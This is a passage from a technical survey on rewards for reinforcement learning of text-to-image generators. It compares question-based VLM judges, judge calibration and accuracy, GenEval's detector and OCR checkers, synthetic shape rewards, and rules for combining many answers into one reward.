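Lin and colleagues argue that splitting a prompt into questions loses meaning that depends on how its parts fit together. Davidsonian Scene Graph produced the question "is the someone happy?" from the prompt "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", but the question could refer to either person.

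They also trained their own judge, CLIP-FlanT5, so that the question could affect how the network represents the image. Many VLMs don't allow this because they process the image before they reach the question. Two years of general progress in VLMs have since outweighed much of that advantage. When Ramos and colleagues replaced CLIP-FlanT5 with Qwen3-VL-4B and changed nothing else, VQAScore's rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.553 to 0.628 on GenAI-Bench and from 0.483 to 0.607 on RichHF, two collections of rated images, but fell from 0.695 to 0.658 on a third, TIFA160.

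The same work compares several scoring methods, all using Qwen3.5-27B as the judge. The first three columns of numbers are rank correlations with human ratings, where 1 means the method ranks the images in the same order as people. The last column is the percentage of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of negation.

| Scoring method | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF | Negation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
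| Davidsonian Scene Graph, hard answers | 0.549 | 0.673 | 0.594 | 34.7 |
| DEPICT's questions, yes-probability | 0.546 | 0.762 | 0.636 | 19.1 |
| DEPICT's questions, agreement with the prompt | 0.671 | 0.763 | 0.612 | 88.3 |
| VQAScore, one question | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 | 84.7 |

Using the probability of "yes" did better than using hard yes-or-no answers on two collections and no better on the third. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using probabilities, because Davidsonian Scene Graph also writes its own questions. VQAScore beat both methods on GenAI-Bench and RichHF. Averaging a whole-prompt score with a score from separate questions gave the highest correlations on all three collections (0.720, 0.780 and 0.667), but only the lead on GenAI-Bench was clearly larger than sampling error.

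These correlations pool images from many prompts. Training compares images made from the same prompt, which differ less, often in only one detail. Only training runs can show whether the whole-prompt question also makes the better reward.

The last column shows the cost of always expecting "yes". For the prompt "a street without cars", a decomposer may write the question "Are there cars?", and an image that follows the prompt then earns almost nothing. Ramos and colleagues have the judge answer each question twice, once from the image and once from the prompt alone, and reward agreement:

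$$a = y_I\,y_T + n_I\,n_T,$$

where $y$ and $n$ are the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and the subscripts stand for image and text. If the judge gives "no" 0.90 from a picture of an empty street and 0.95 from the prompt, and "yes" 0.10 and 0.05, the score is 0.86. Expecting "yes" would have given 0.10. The answer from the text does not involve the image, so a training program could compute it once per prompt and store it with the questions.

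DEPICT's questions have no fixed expected answer, so the 19.1 per cent may overstate the danger for decomposers whose questions all treat "yes" as success. But Davidsonian Scene Graph words its questions that way and reached only 34.7 per cent.

### Ties, noise and calibration

Before settling on separate questions and graded answers, Huang and colleagues ran a small pilot comparison with two images for the prompt "A tree in front partially hides a bench behind it". One of the images got the arrangement wrong. Their judge, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, first rated each image overall from 0 to 10, and both ratings were 0.848 after rescaling to between 0 and 1. They then asked it whether the tree partially hides the bench. The probability it assigned to "yes" was 0.592 for the wrong image and 0.914 for the correct one.

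This comparison used a single pair of images and changed two things at once. The question became specific, and the score became a probability instead of a number the judge wrote out. The question was also about the one detail known to differ between the images. Still, the pair illustrates how a hard yes-or-no answer can fail. Both probabilities are above one half, so the judge would have answered "yes" for both images and they would have tied.

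Graded answers almost never tie exactly, so the generator can learn even from a group of similar images. This is their main benefit, but it is also a risk because the group-relative advantage inflates tiny differences. If four correct images receive average yes-probabilities of 0.990, 0.991, 0.992 and 0.993, their advantages range from −1.34 to +1.34, just as they did for the four mug images whose rewards ranged from 0.50 to 1.00. Unless the small constant in the denominator dampens them, differences that are probably meaningless affect the generator's training as much as a missing book does.

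Huang and colleagues also trained Bagel with each kind of answer. Its GenEval score was 84.0 before training, 85.1 after training with graded answers, and 84.0 after training with hard ones. On TIIF-Bench, the model trained with graded answers scored 79.5 on long prompts and 78.9 on short ones, while the model trained with hard answers scored 78.9 and 79.0. These results slightly favour graded answers, but differences this small could easily come from chance variation between training runs.

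A yes-probability of 0.8 means an 80 per cent chance that the image meets the requirement only if the judge is calibrated, meaning that about 80 per cent of the requirements it scores at 0.8 are met. A VLM's training does not guarantee calibration. The model learns which words are likely to follow an image and a question, and later tuning towards decisive, helpful replies can push the probabilities towards 0 or 1 without making the answers more accurate.

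Some miscalibration is harmless in group-relative training. Adding 0.1 to every reward in a group, or halving them all, leaves the advantages unchanged. Miscalibration matters when the judge's confidence varies from question to question. If the score for "Is there a mug?" goes from 0.02 to 0.98 when a mug appears, but the score for "Are the mugs to the left of the book?" goes only from 0.45 to 0.60 when the mugs move to the correct side, then position counts for less than a sixth as much as presence. Yes-or-no answers would weight the two equally. A graded reward can therefore undervalue requirements that are hard for the judge, which may well be hard for the generator too.

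### How often the answers are right

Before choosing a judge for training, Ban and colleagues measured the accuracy of several judges' hard answers. They compared these with the annotator's answers to 1,810 questions about 100 images, each made by SD3-Medium from a real user's prompt. Gemini-3-flash matched the annotator on 93.0 per cent of the questions and Qwen3.5-27B on 91.9 per cent.

These figures make the judges look somewhat better than they are, because the annotator answered "yes" to 1,268 questions and "no" to only 505. A program that always answered "yes" would have been right about 70 per cent of the time. Specificity, the share of unmet requirements that a judge marks as unmet, is more informative. It was between 0.81 and 0.85 for these two judges, so they gave credit for roughly one unmet requirement in six. Their overall accuracy implies that they wrongly rejected only about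 4 per cent of the requirements that the images met.

A third judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, was only about five percentage points less accurate than the two better judges, but it answered "yes" for 51 per cent of unmet requirements (a specificity of 0.49), as well as for 99 per cent of met ones. Fixing a mistake in the image therefore raised the chance of a "yes" by just 0.48, compared with about 0.79 for the other two. This makes the judge a much weaker training signal for the generator than its accuracy suggests.

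The test relies on one annotator, so it doesn't measure how often two careful people would disagree. Its images also come from a generator that still made many mistakes. As training removes the obvious ones, more of the cases the judge sees will be borderline, and its accuracy may fall.

Ban and colleagues compared sending each question in a separate call with sending all of an image's questions in a single call. The single call was more accurate for every judge, by at most 1.7 percentage points. But the two formats produced the same answer only 93.8 per cent of the time, so for an image with 18 questions, about one answer depends on which format is used.

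Separate calls can produce contradictory answers, as they did for the portrait of Vishnu with eight arms. Gemini-3-flash answered "no" when asked whether the figure had exactly eight arms, but "yes" when asked whether four arms came from the left shoulder and "yes" for the right. In a single call it answered "no" to all three, which is at least consistent.

Accuracy probably differs a good deal between kinds of question, but Ban and colleagues give no breakdown for counting, spatial relations or written text. In the Vishnu example, all the judges agreed that the figure wore a yellow dhoti and a jewelled crown, but they disagreed about which hand held the sword or the bow. On details of this kind, Qwen3-VL-32B often answered "yes" where the annotator had answered "no".

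### A checker trained for the task

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *REVEALER*, trained a VLM specifically to decide whether a generated image contains each element of its prompt, rather than to answer general questions about pictures. For each element, the model writes the coordinates of a box around the relevant part of the image, then a short explanation, and finally a score from 0 to 1. For abstract elements, it learns to leave the box empty and consider the whole image.

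The training examples came from EvalMuse-40K, which labels whether each image shows each element of its prompt. An object detector supplied the boxes, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations. Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small VLM, first learned to imitate 5,000 of these examples. It was then trained with GRPO, the method also used to train image generators, on about 20,000 examples in which it still misjudged at least one element. The reward depended on the format of the reply, the position of the boxes, and how close each score was to the reference.

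REVEALER raised accuracy on EvalMuse-40K from the original model's 65.9 per cent to 85.5 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger model, reached 81.3 per cent with TIFA's method. Part of REVEALER's lead may come from learning how this collection's annotators decide what counts as present or missing. That can't explain the whole lead, because REVEALER also led on three collections it had not trained on, for example by 86.5 to 80.8 per cent on RichHF.

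Shi and colleagues report 87.2 per cent accuracy for concrete elements and 84.7 per cent for abstract ones, and they name counting and location as strengths. Those strengths may depend on finding the object first. Accuracy fell from 89.6 per cent with a well-placed box to 76.3 per cent with a badly placed one, and nearly half of the explanations given with badly placed boxes contained invented details.

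Training REVEALER took about 136 GPU-hours, while a generator can need thousands. Running it takes more compute than reading a single-token yes-probability, because it has to generate many tokens for a box and an explanation. Shi and colleagues tested REVEALER by grading existing images, so its value as a reward is still unknown.

Results from the two accuracy tests are not directly comparable. Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.3 per cent on EvalMuse-40K, while Gemini-3-flash, a lighter model from the same family, scored 93.0 per cent on the Arena questions. Accuracy depends heavily on the images, questions and annotators, so accuracy on one set of prompts is only a rough guide to accuracy on another.

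### What errors do to the reward

Suppose a judge answers 18 questions about an image, close to the average for the Arena training prompts, and each answer is right with probability 0.92, independently of the others. On average it gets $18 \times 0.08 = 1.44$ answers wrong. It gets all 18 right with probability $0.92^{18}$, or 22 per cent of the time. The errors give the share of "yes" answers a standard deviation of

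$$\sqrt{\frac{0.92\times 0.08}{18}}\approx 0.064.$$

Each requirement adds 1/18, or 0.056, to the reward, so the noise is slightly larger than the gain from meeting one more. If one image meets all 18 requirements and another meets 17, the judge gives the better image the higher score about 59 per cent of the time, the lower score about 20 per cent of the time, and the same score otherwise.

Reinforcement learning can tolerate noise of this size because it averages over many images. Each update in Ban and colleagues' training used 24 images for each of 48 prompts, or 1,152 in all. Over hundreds of updates, random errors mostly cancel out.

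The assumption of independence is doubtful, however. A small or blurred object can lead to wrong answers about its presence, colour and position. In a batched reply, the judge writes each answer after the earlier ones and can carry a mistake forward. Prerequisites also let one answer affect the credit for others. When Gemini-3-flash answered all the questions about the Vishnu portrait in a single call, it found no peepal tree, so the scoring program skipped the questions about green leaves, bark and dappled sunlight and gave no credit for them. When Gemini-3-flash answered one question at a time, it found the tree.

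If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of $r$, the variance of the average is $1 + 17r$ times what it would be with independent errors. A correlation of only 0.1 would raise the standard deviation from 0.064 to about 0.105, nearly as much as two requirements contribute to the score. More images would also have either no wrong answers or several.

Errors that recur on every image matter more than any of this, because averaging does not remove them. A judge that can't tell three mugs from two might always answer "yes" to "Are there exactly two mugs?" Every image in the group then receives the same credit, which disappears when the program subtracts the group mean. The advantages still look normal, but a correct count no longer raises an image's advantage, however many images the judge scores. A judge that miscounts at random 8 per cent of the time is far more useful. It says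 "yes" to 92 per cent of correct counts and 8 per cent of wrong ones, so over enough images, correct counts receive more credit.

A recurring error does more damage when a visible feature of the image triggers it. If the vision-language model counts any dense fan of arms as eight arms, images with a fan score higher than images without one, and each update makes the generator more likely to draw fans. Generators do learn to exploit such errors.

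A judge with an overall accuracy of 92 per cent might make occasional errors on every kind of question, or it might always fail on one kind that makes up 8 per cent of the list and get everything else right. A breakdown by question type would help to tell these cases apart, so its absence from the Arena test is a weakness.

### The cost of asking

With 18.5 questions per image, 1,152 images per update and 1,000 updates, a training run needs about 21 million answers. Batching all of an image's questions into one call reduces this to 1.15 million calls, though the judge still has to write a full list of answers each time. The decomposer adds little work by comparison, since it makes a single pass over 10,000 prompts. VQAScore needs no decomposer and only one short answer per image.

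Even with batching, the judge can occupy more hardware than the generator. Ban and colleagues trained SD3.5-Medium on eight GPUs, and they describe a typical judge pool as 40 copies of Qwen3.5-27B, each on its own GPU. Huang and colleagues keep the rest of the program running while the judge answers, and they report that the remaining delay is negligible. This saves time for the generator but doesn't reduce the judge's computation.

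Using a paid judge on another company's servers removes the need for those GPUs, but the provider charges for each call. The provider may also change the model mid-run, and not every service returns the token probabilities needed for a graded score. Ban and colleagues accepted a loss of 1.1 percentage points in accuracy to train with Qwen3.5-27B, which was easier to serve at that scale. They kept Gemini-3-flash for ranking the commercial generators, which was a far smaller job.

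## What do object detectors and OCR check, and does training on them work?

Object detectors and OCR systems can check some requirements without a model that answers questions. They are much smaller than a typical VLM judge, and they make it easier to see why an image failed. Much of the evidence that reinforcement learning makes flow models more faithful to prompts comes from training with these tools as the reward, usually through the GenEval benchmark's checker.

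### GenEval's checker, step by step

*GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses templates to generate 553 test prompts in six categories: a single object, two objects, a count from two to four, a coloured object, two objects in a stated position, and two objects of different colours. A generator makes four images for each prompt.

The checker first runs Mask2Former, an object detector trained on COCO, a set of photographs labelled with 80 kinds of everyday object. For each object it finds, Mask2Former gives a category, a box, a mask marking the exact pixels, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The checker keeps detections with confidence above 0.3. For the prompt "a photo of a book and a laptop", no further checks are needed, and the image passes if these detections include at least one of each. An image with three books and two laptops also passes, because the checker penalises extra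 objects only in the counting category.

To check a count, the program compares the number of boxes with the number in the prompt. Mask2Former tends to draw extra, low-confidence boxes when an image contains several objects of one kind, so the program raises the confidence threshold to 0.9 when counting. This change improved agreement with human annotators from 0.37 to 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The detector may still merge overlapping objects into one box.

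To check a colour, the program crops the image to the object's box, paints everything outside the mask grey, and gives the result to CLIP. CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a red bicycle" for each of ten colours, and the program picks the colour in the closest match. CLIP is poor at matching colours to objects when there are several, but the crop leaves only one object. For prompts with two coloured objects, agreement with annotators (kappa) was 0.01 using the whole image and 0.49 using the crop and grey background, compared with 0.65 between two annotators. Errors occur when the mask covers a hole in the object, because the background colour shows through. The program must also pick one of the ten colours, so a turquoise mug has to count as blue, green or one of the other eight.

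Position depends on the centres of the two boxes. Object B is to the right of object A if

$$x_B > x_A + 0.1\,(w_A + w_B),$$

where $x$ is the horizontal centre of a box and $w$ its width. The same rule, with the signs or the axis changed, covers left, above and below. The second term prevents two merged objects from counting as side by side because their centres differ by a pixel. It is a lenient requirement, however. If both objects are 200 pixels wide, centres 41 pixels apart are enough, even though the boxes then overlap across most of their width.

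An image scores 1 if it passes every check for its prompt and 0 otherwise. The program averages these scores within each category and then across the six categories.

### How often people agree with the checker

Ghosh and colleagues collected 6,000 annotations of 1,200 images, five for each image. Two thirds of the images came from generators of the time, and the rest were retrieved from the web. The table shows how often the checker's verdict matched an annotator's, and how often two annotators matched each other.

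| Category | Checker and annotator | Two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 95% | 99% |
| Two objects | 80% | 87% |
| Counting | 82% | 90% |
| Colour | 81% | 85% |
| Position | 82% | 80% |
| Two coloured objects | 80% | 85% |
| Overall | 83% | 88% |

On the 860 images where all five annotators agreed, the checker matched them 91 per cent of the time. Percentage agreement overstates the checker's ability when most images in a category get the same verdict. Nearly every single-object image was correct, so the checker's 95 per cent agreement in that category gives a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of about zero. CLIP's similarity score, with a separate pass mark tuned for each category, reached 80 per cent agreement overall, not far behind the checker. The checker's lead over CLIP was largest for position, at 14 percentage points, followed by counting, at 9.

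The checker also seems stricter than people. It gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 an overall score of 0.50, while the annotators gave it 0.57. For IF-XL, the strongest generator in the study, the scores were 0.61 and 0.72. The annotators saw only a sample of the prompts, so the gaps are approximate.

For training, the kinds of error the detector makes matter more than its overall error rate. It can merge the boxes of overlapping objects, which lowers the reward for images that contain them, and Mask2Former is less accurate on clip art and other simple drawings than on photographs. A generator can therefore raise its reward by spacing objects apart and making them look photographic, even when the prompt doesn't call for it. The agreement figures are also for images from 2023. A later test, GenEval2, replaced the detector with a VLM judge because the detector's results had come to agree less with human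 judgments on images from stronger generators.

### From a verdict to a reward

A pass-or-fail score gives the same zero to an image with three of four requested giraffes and an image with none. Liu and colleagues kept GenEval's detection steps for Flow-GRPO but added partial credit. For counting, the reward is

$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|}{N_{\text{ref}}},$$

where $N_{\text{gen}}$ is the number of objects the detector finds and $N_{\text{ref}}$ the number requested. Three giraffes instead of four earn 0.75, and so do five. The same mistake costs more when the prompt asks for fewer objects: one mug instead of two earns only 0.5. The formula has no lower limit as Liu and colleagues print it, so five mugs instead of two would earn −0.5. The group-relative advantage works just as well with negative rewards.

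For colours and positions, an image gets part of the reward for having the right number of objects, and the rest if the colour or position is also correct. The object count therefore acts like a prerequisite in a question graph. An image with a bench on the wrong side of a bear scores higher than one with a bear and no bench, so the generator can learn to draw both objects before it learns to arrange them.

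Written text needs a different comparison. An OCR system reads the lettering in the image, and a program computes the edit distance, the smallest number of single characters to insert, delete or replace to turn what it read into the requested text. The reward is

$$r = \max\!\Big(1 - \frac{N_e}{N_{\text{ref}}},\,0\Big),$$

where $N_e$ is the edit distance and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of characters requested. A sign that reads "OPFN" instead of "OPEN" needs one replacement in four characters and earns 0.75. "CLOSED" needs four edits and earns nothing, however crisp the letters are. One wrong letter costs 0.25 on this sign but only 0.05 in a slogan of 20 characters.

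The OCR reward checks only the characters, so black letters on a white page get the full reward even if the prompt asks for a neon sign in a rainy street. *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Instantaneous Trajectory Distribution Matching* (2026) reports that several earlier methods trained on text accuracy collapsed to images with plain backgrounds when the generator sampled without classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that runs the network with and without the prompt at each step and exaggerates the difference. With guidance, the same methods kept the scene but failed to make the text legible.

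Detector rewards are older than Flow-GRPO. In *Bridging the Gap*, Niu, Tang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a score that combined the detector's confidence in each object with how closely the detected counts matched the prompt. They sent gradients back through the detector instead of using reinforcement learning. As printed, their count formula wrongly compares each detected count with every count in the prompt, including those for other objects. If the prompt asks for four people and one pair of skis, a correct image gets a count score of 0.625, and so does an image with one person and four pairs of skis. The confidence term does not distinguish the two images either, because it averages over the boxes for each kind of object.

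### What training on these rewards achieved

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), an openly available flow model, separately on GenEval-style prompts and on prompts for signs. They generated the GenEval-style prompts with GenEval's program and removed any that matched a test prompt, even with the two objects in reverse order. They included the most prompts for the tasks the model did worst. Of every 17 prompts, 7 tested position, 5 tested counting and 3 tested pairs of coloured objects, and none tested single objects.

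The first two score columns below come from the standard test. For the next two, Liu and colleagues trained on 60 kinds of object and tested on 20 others.

| Category | Before | After | Unseen objects, before | Unseen objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Colour | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
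| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Two coloured objects | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

The trained model scored 0.95, ahead of GPT-4o at 0.84. That lead probably reflects training on this kind of prompt more than a general advantage in following instructions. The reward and the test also used the same detector and colour classifier, so the score means that 95 per cent of the images passed the automatic check, averaged across the categories. People might accept more or fewer, and an agreement rate of 83 per cent, measured on much weaker generators, isn't enough to tell which.

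The results on unseen objects are more convincing evidence of a general skill, although the same checker produced them. The generator's score for positioning objects absent from training rose from 0.26 to 0.84, which memorising how to place particular pairs of objects would not explain. The score is still well below the 0.99 on the standard test, so part of what the generator learned seems tied to the training objects. Counting carried over less well to larger numbers. After training on counts of two to four, the share of correct images for five or six objects rose from 0.13 to 0.48. Some of the remaining failures may be the detector's, since crowded images give it more chances to merge boxes.

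On the sign prompts, text accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.92. This score is the reward averaged over 1,000 test prompts, so it measures the average share of correct characters, not the share of signs without a mistake. If a generator got 92 per cent of characters right and its errors were independent, a ten-character sign would be flawless about 43 per cent of the time. Real errors probably cluster in a few bad signs, which would make the share of flawless signs higher.

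Liu and colleagues also tested the GenEval-trained model on T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with different objects, kinds of relation and scoring. The score for flat spatial relations nearly doubled, from 0.285 to 0.545. Scores rose less for depth relations (0.374 to 0.447), counting (0.593 to 0.675), shape (0.567 to 0.613) and colour (0.799 to 0.838). The score for non-spatial relations hardly changed (0.315 to 0.320), and texture fell slightly (0.734 to 0.724). The gains were largest where the reward had checked something similar, although shape also improved and the reward didn't check it.

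Skills carried over even less between counting objects and drawing letters. *V-GRPO* (2026) reports that the Flow-GRPO model trained on GenEval prompts scored only 0.66 on text, and the one trained on text scored only 0.66 on GenEval. Both scores were small improvements on the original generator. Training on several rewards avoids much of this narrowness. *V-GRPO*'s own model, which learned from multiple rewards in stages, scored 0.91 on both tasks after 580 steps.

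### Later methods on the same task

Later training methods reached similar scores with less computation. Zhang and colleagues trained a model by reusing good images, and after 1,020 steps it scored 0.88 on GenEval, compared with 0.68 for Flow-GRPO. Across their tasks, their method matched Flow-GRPO's final performance in about a third of the steps, and its best scores were 0.96 on GenEval and 0.93 on text rendering. On T2I-CompBench++ it averaged 0.579 against Flow-GRPO's 0.573, but the average leaves out texture, the only category in which Flow-GRPO had made the generator worse.

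Zheng and colleagues report a rise from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 steps, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. Their gain looks larger than it is because they sampled without classifier-free guidance, which halves the computation in each denoising step but makes the untrained generator far worse. With guidance, the same generator starts at 0.63, so more than half of the improvement only makes up for the missing guidance. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports 0.95 for Zheng and colleagues' method and 0.96 for the method it proposes.

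Differences this small mean little, because Ghosh and colleagues found that a generator's overall score varies by 0.01 to 0.02 with the random seed alone. Scores for individual categories are somewhat more informative. On pairs of coloured objects, Flow-GRPO, the method of Zheng and colleagues and the one in *Rethinking the Design Space* all scored 0.86 or 0.87. Errors by the colour classifier don't seem to set a limit at that level, since *Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching* (2026) reports 0.94 in this category for a version of SD3.5-M that needs only four denoising steps. That model was worse at positions, with 0.87 against Flow-GRPO's 0.99, and its overall score was 0.94.

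### Shapes that a program can check without a learned model

Every checker described so far contains a neural network whose mistakes can enter the reward. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, removed the network from the checker by using simpler pictures. Their prompts ask for circles, squares and triangles in eight colours on a plain background, for example "Place the purple circle below the yellow square." The requirements cover colour, shape, counts (including comparisons such as "twice as many"), position, relative size, and contact or containment.

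Li and colleagues build each scene before writing its prompt, so every prompt has a solution. Their program places coloured shapes on a canvas, lists every true statement about the arrangement, selects some as requirements, and words them using templates. Testing requirements in pairs would not guarantee a solution, because any two of "A contains B", "B contains C" and "C contains A" are compatible, but no picture satisfies all three.

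The checking program marks the pixels that fall within each colour's range of hues and groups touching pixels into objects. It classifies each object as a circle, square or triangle by measuring its outline, then matches the objects to those in the prompt. To decide whether red circles are to the left of blue squares, it computes the average centre of each group and requires a minimum gap between them. An image with half the required gap earns half the credit for that relation.

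A program of this kind always gives the same image the same score, but the score can still be wrong. Generated shapes have blurred edges and shaded colours, so someone has to decide where purple ends and pink begins. Li and colleagues set these boundaries using 3,947 human judgements. In a later audit of images from four generators, the program agreed with an annotator on 454 of 508 clear cases, or 89 per cent. After they adjusted the program using this audit, it agreed on 95 per cent of the same cases. The second figure is probably too high because the program was adjusted and tested on the same labels.

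The training reward is a weighted sum of partial credits multiplied by a penalty. When the prompt includes a relation, each group's count, shape, layout and size together carry 55 per cent of the weight. Relations carry 15 per cent, and the rest covers forbidden content, surplus objects and the background. If an image has the right shapes on the wrong sides but is otherwise correct, the weighted sum is 0.85. The failed relation multiplies this by 0.25, so the reward is about 0.21. The penalty prevents the generator from getting most of the reward when it fails the hardest requirement. Surplus objects also reduce the reward, whereas most of GenEval does not penalise them.

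Li and colleagues trained SD3.5-M with Flow-GRPO for 3,000 updates. Each update used 32 prompts, with 24 images per prompt. One training set, here called easy shapes, contained short prompts with at most one kind of requirement beyond colour, shape and count. A harder set followed the distribution of their benchmark, VVRBench, in which an image passes only if it meets every requirement. They also trained on rewards from GenEval2 and OCR, alone and in equal mixtures with easy shapes.

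| Training reward | VVRBench | GenEval | GenEval2 | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.028 | 0.616 | 0.237 | 0.476 |
| Easy shapes | 0.283 | 0.729 | 0.268 | 0.587 |
| Harder shapes | 0.466 | 0.709 | 0.360 | 0.536 |
| GenEval2 | 0.039 | 0.688 | 0.454 | 0.501 |
| GenEval2 and easy shapes | 0.218 | 0.718 | 0.478 | 0.532 |
| OCR | 0.036 | 0.625 | 0.225 | 0.962 |
| OCR and easy shapes | 0.247 | 0.678 | 0.252 | 0.941 |

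Training on easy prompts taught the generator to meet single requirements more reliably than many at once. On the most complex fifth of VVRBench, the model trained on easy shapes averaged 0.87 in partial credit for counts but got every count right in only 15 per cent of images. Training on harder shapes raised these figures to 0.97 and 48 per cent. When a prompt has many requirements, average partial credit is therefore a poor guide to how often an image meets all of them.

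Training only on coloured shapes also improved results on natural prompts. It raised the GenEval score by 0.11, about a third of the gain that Liu and colleagues obtained by using GenEval's checker directly, though their settings differed. It also did better on GenEval than training on GenEval2's reward, mostly in position and counting. On GenEval2, easy shapes brought a gain of only 0.03, which could easily be due to chance because the comparison used just 80 prompts. Harder shapes brought a larger gain of 0.12.

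Text accuracy rose by 0.11 even though no training prompt asked for lettering. The test used about 1,000 prompts, so the gain is unlikely to be chance, but it is unclear why training on circles and squares improved spelling. Training directly on OCR was far more effective, raising text accuracy to 0.96.

Human judgements support the claim that the skills carry over. Annotators compared images for 160 natural prompts and preferred the model trained on easy shapes to the original in 71.6 per cent of comparisons (95 per cent confidence interval about 66 to 77). They preferred the model trained on both easy shapes and GenEval2 to the one trained on GenEval2 alone in 58.6 per cent. However, training on flat shapes slightly lowered scores on an aesthetic measure and one of the preference measures. For one natural prompt, the generator also drew a vase as a flat shape without shading. Mixing in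 GenEval2 prompts restored the shading. All these results come from one generator and one training method.

### Requirements outside their reach

The earlier prompt for two red mugs to the left of a blue teapot, beside a sign that says OPEN, produced eight questions. A detector limited to COCO's categories could help with only the three about the mugs' presence, number and colour, because COCO has cups but no teapots and no signs except stop signs. An OCR system could find the word "OPEN", but without a way to locate the sign, it would accept the word even if it were printed on a mug.

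Detectors that accept any noun as input would solve the teapot problem, and Ghosh and colleagues expected better detectors to widen the range of objects that can be checked. But such detectors would not help with actions, because a dog chasing a cat and a dog sitting beside a cat can produce the same two boxes. Parts of objects are also difficult. GenEval's detector can count people but not their fingers, and it could not count Vishnu's eight arms. Boxes also cannot show whether an image is a watercolour, and a faithful watercolour may even fail the object checks if the detector does not recognise the painted objects.

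GenEval's longest prompts name two objects and two colours, while the training prompts from Arena have a median of 17 questions each. Li and colleagues show that a program can check long lists of requirements the same way it checks short ones, if each requirement has a rule written for it. But prompts from real users mix counts and positions with moods, materials, poses and artistic styles, and nobody has written pixel rules for most of those.

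## How do many answers become one reward?

For each image, the checker returns one answer per question, but the update needs a single number. Most methods take a plain average. Feng and colleagues average the results of ten pass-or-fail criteria, although they mention weights that adapt to the prompt in their abstract. Wang and colleagues average a LLaVA model's yes-probabilities rather than pass-or-fail results.

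Every rule described here gives its highest reward to an image that meets all the requirements, but the rules differ in how they rank images that meet only some requirements. A generator in training produces mostly images of this second kind, so the ranking strongly affects what it learns.

### The main rules

| Rule | Reward for an image | Partial success it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | Share of "yes" answers, or the average yes-probability | None, but it treats all requirements as equal and independent |
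| All-or-nothing | 1 if every answer is "yes", otherwise 0 | Everything short of a perfect image |
| Geometric mean | The $N$ yes-probabilities multiplied together, then the $N$-th root | Most of the credit for other requirements when one probability is close to zero |
| Weighted mean | Average in which some questions count more | Success on requirements with little or no weight |
| Dependency rule | Plain mean, with "no" for any question whose prerequisite failed | "Yes" answers that depend on a failed prerequisite |

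Ban and colleagues train with the dependency rule. If $y_q$ is 1 when the judge answers "yes" to question $q$ and 0 otherwise, the rule replaces each answer with

$$\tilde y_q = y_q \prod_{p\,\in\,\text{Pa}(q)} \tilde y_p,$$

where $\text{Pa}(q)$ is the set of prerequisites of $q$. One failed prerequisite makes the product zero. The formula uses the corrected answers on the right-hand side, so a failure also passes down a chain: without a teapot there is no credit for its lid, or for the lid's colour.

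### Four images of mugs and a teapot

The prompt "two red mugs to the left of a blue teapot, beside a sign that says OPEN" gave eight questions. Suppose the generator makes four images from it. Image A has a green teapot. Image B has no teapot, but the VLM judge still answers "yes" when asked whether the teapot is blue and whether the mugs are to its left. In image C the sign reads "OPFN". Image D matches the prompt. The table gives each image's reward, with its group-relative advantage in brackets.

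| Image | Plain mean | All-or-nothing | Dependency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: green teapot | 0.875 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.58) | 0.875 (+0.23) |
| B: no teapot | 0.875 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.58) | 0.625 (−1.61) |
| C: sign reads "OPFN" | 0.875 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.58) | 0.875 (+0.23) |
| D: correct | 1 (+1.73) | 1 (+1.73) | 1 (+1.15) |

A, B and C each fail one question, so the plain mean gives them the same score. The update therefore discourages all three equally, although B lacks a whole object and C has one wrong letter. All-or-nothing scoring produces the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between trailing by 0.125 and trailing by 1.

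The dependency rule removes B's undeserved credit for colour and position. B now ranks last, and A and C score slightly above the group's mean. Rewarding A and C despite their mistakes is reasonable as long as the generator often leaves objects out.

Besides producing ties, the plain mean can give a higher reward for omitting an object than for drawing it badly. Suppose another image shows a green teapot on the wrong side of the mugs. It fails two questions and scores 0.75, less than the 0.875 that B scores with no teapot. As long as the judge gives credit for absent teapots, the update discourages flawed attempts that the generator could improve on. Under the dependency rule, the bad teapot scores 0.75 and the missing one 0.625.

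A weighted mean can change the ranking in a similar way. If the wording of the sign counts three times as much as any other question, A and B score 0.9, C scores 0.7 and D scores 1. C's advantage is then −1.61, the same as B's under the dependency rule. The dependency rule also acts as a weighting, because an object counts for more when the prompt says more about it. This weighting may suit users, who often describe at length what they care about, but it also depends on how finely the decomposer splits the description.

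Huang and colleagues address undeserved positive advantages in a related task, where Bagel generates an image and then revises it. A revision can score above its group's mean without improving on the original image. They give every such revision the group's lowest reward, so that its advantage is not positive. With this correction, Bagel scored 79.5 on the long prompts of TIIF-Bench, compared with 77.8 without it, and 84.2 on GenEval, compared with 83.7. The correction needs a first image for comparison, which ordinary generation does not provide.

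### When the judge misses an object

The dependency rule makes some of the judge's answers much more important than others. If the judge overlooks the teapot in image D, the score drops from 1 to 0.875 under the plain mean but to 0.625 under the dependency rule, because the image also loses credit for the teapot's colour and position, which were correct.

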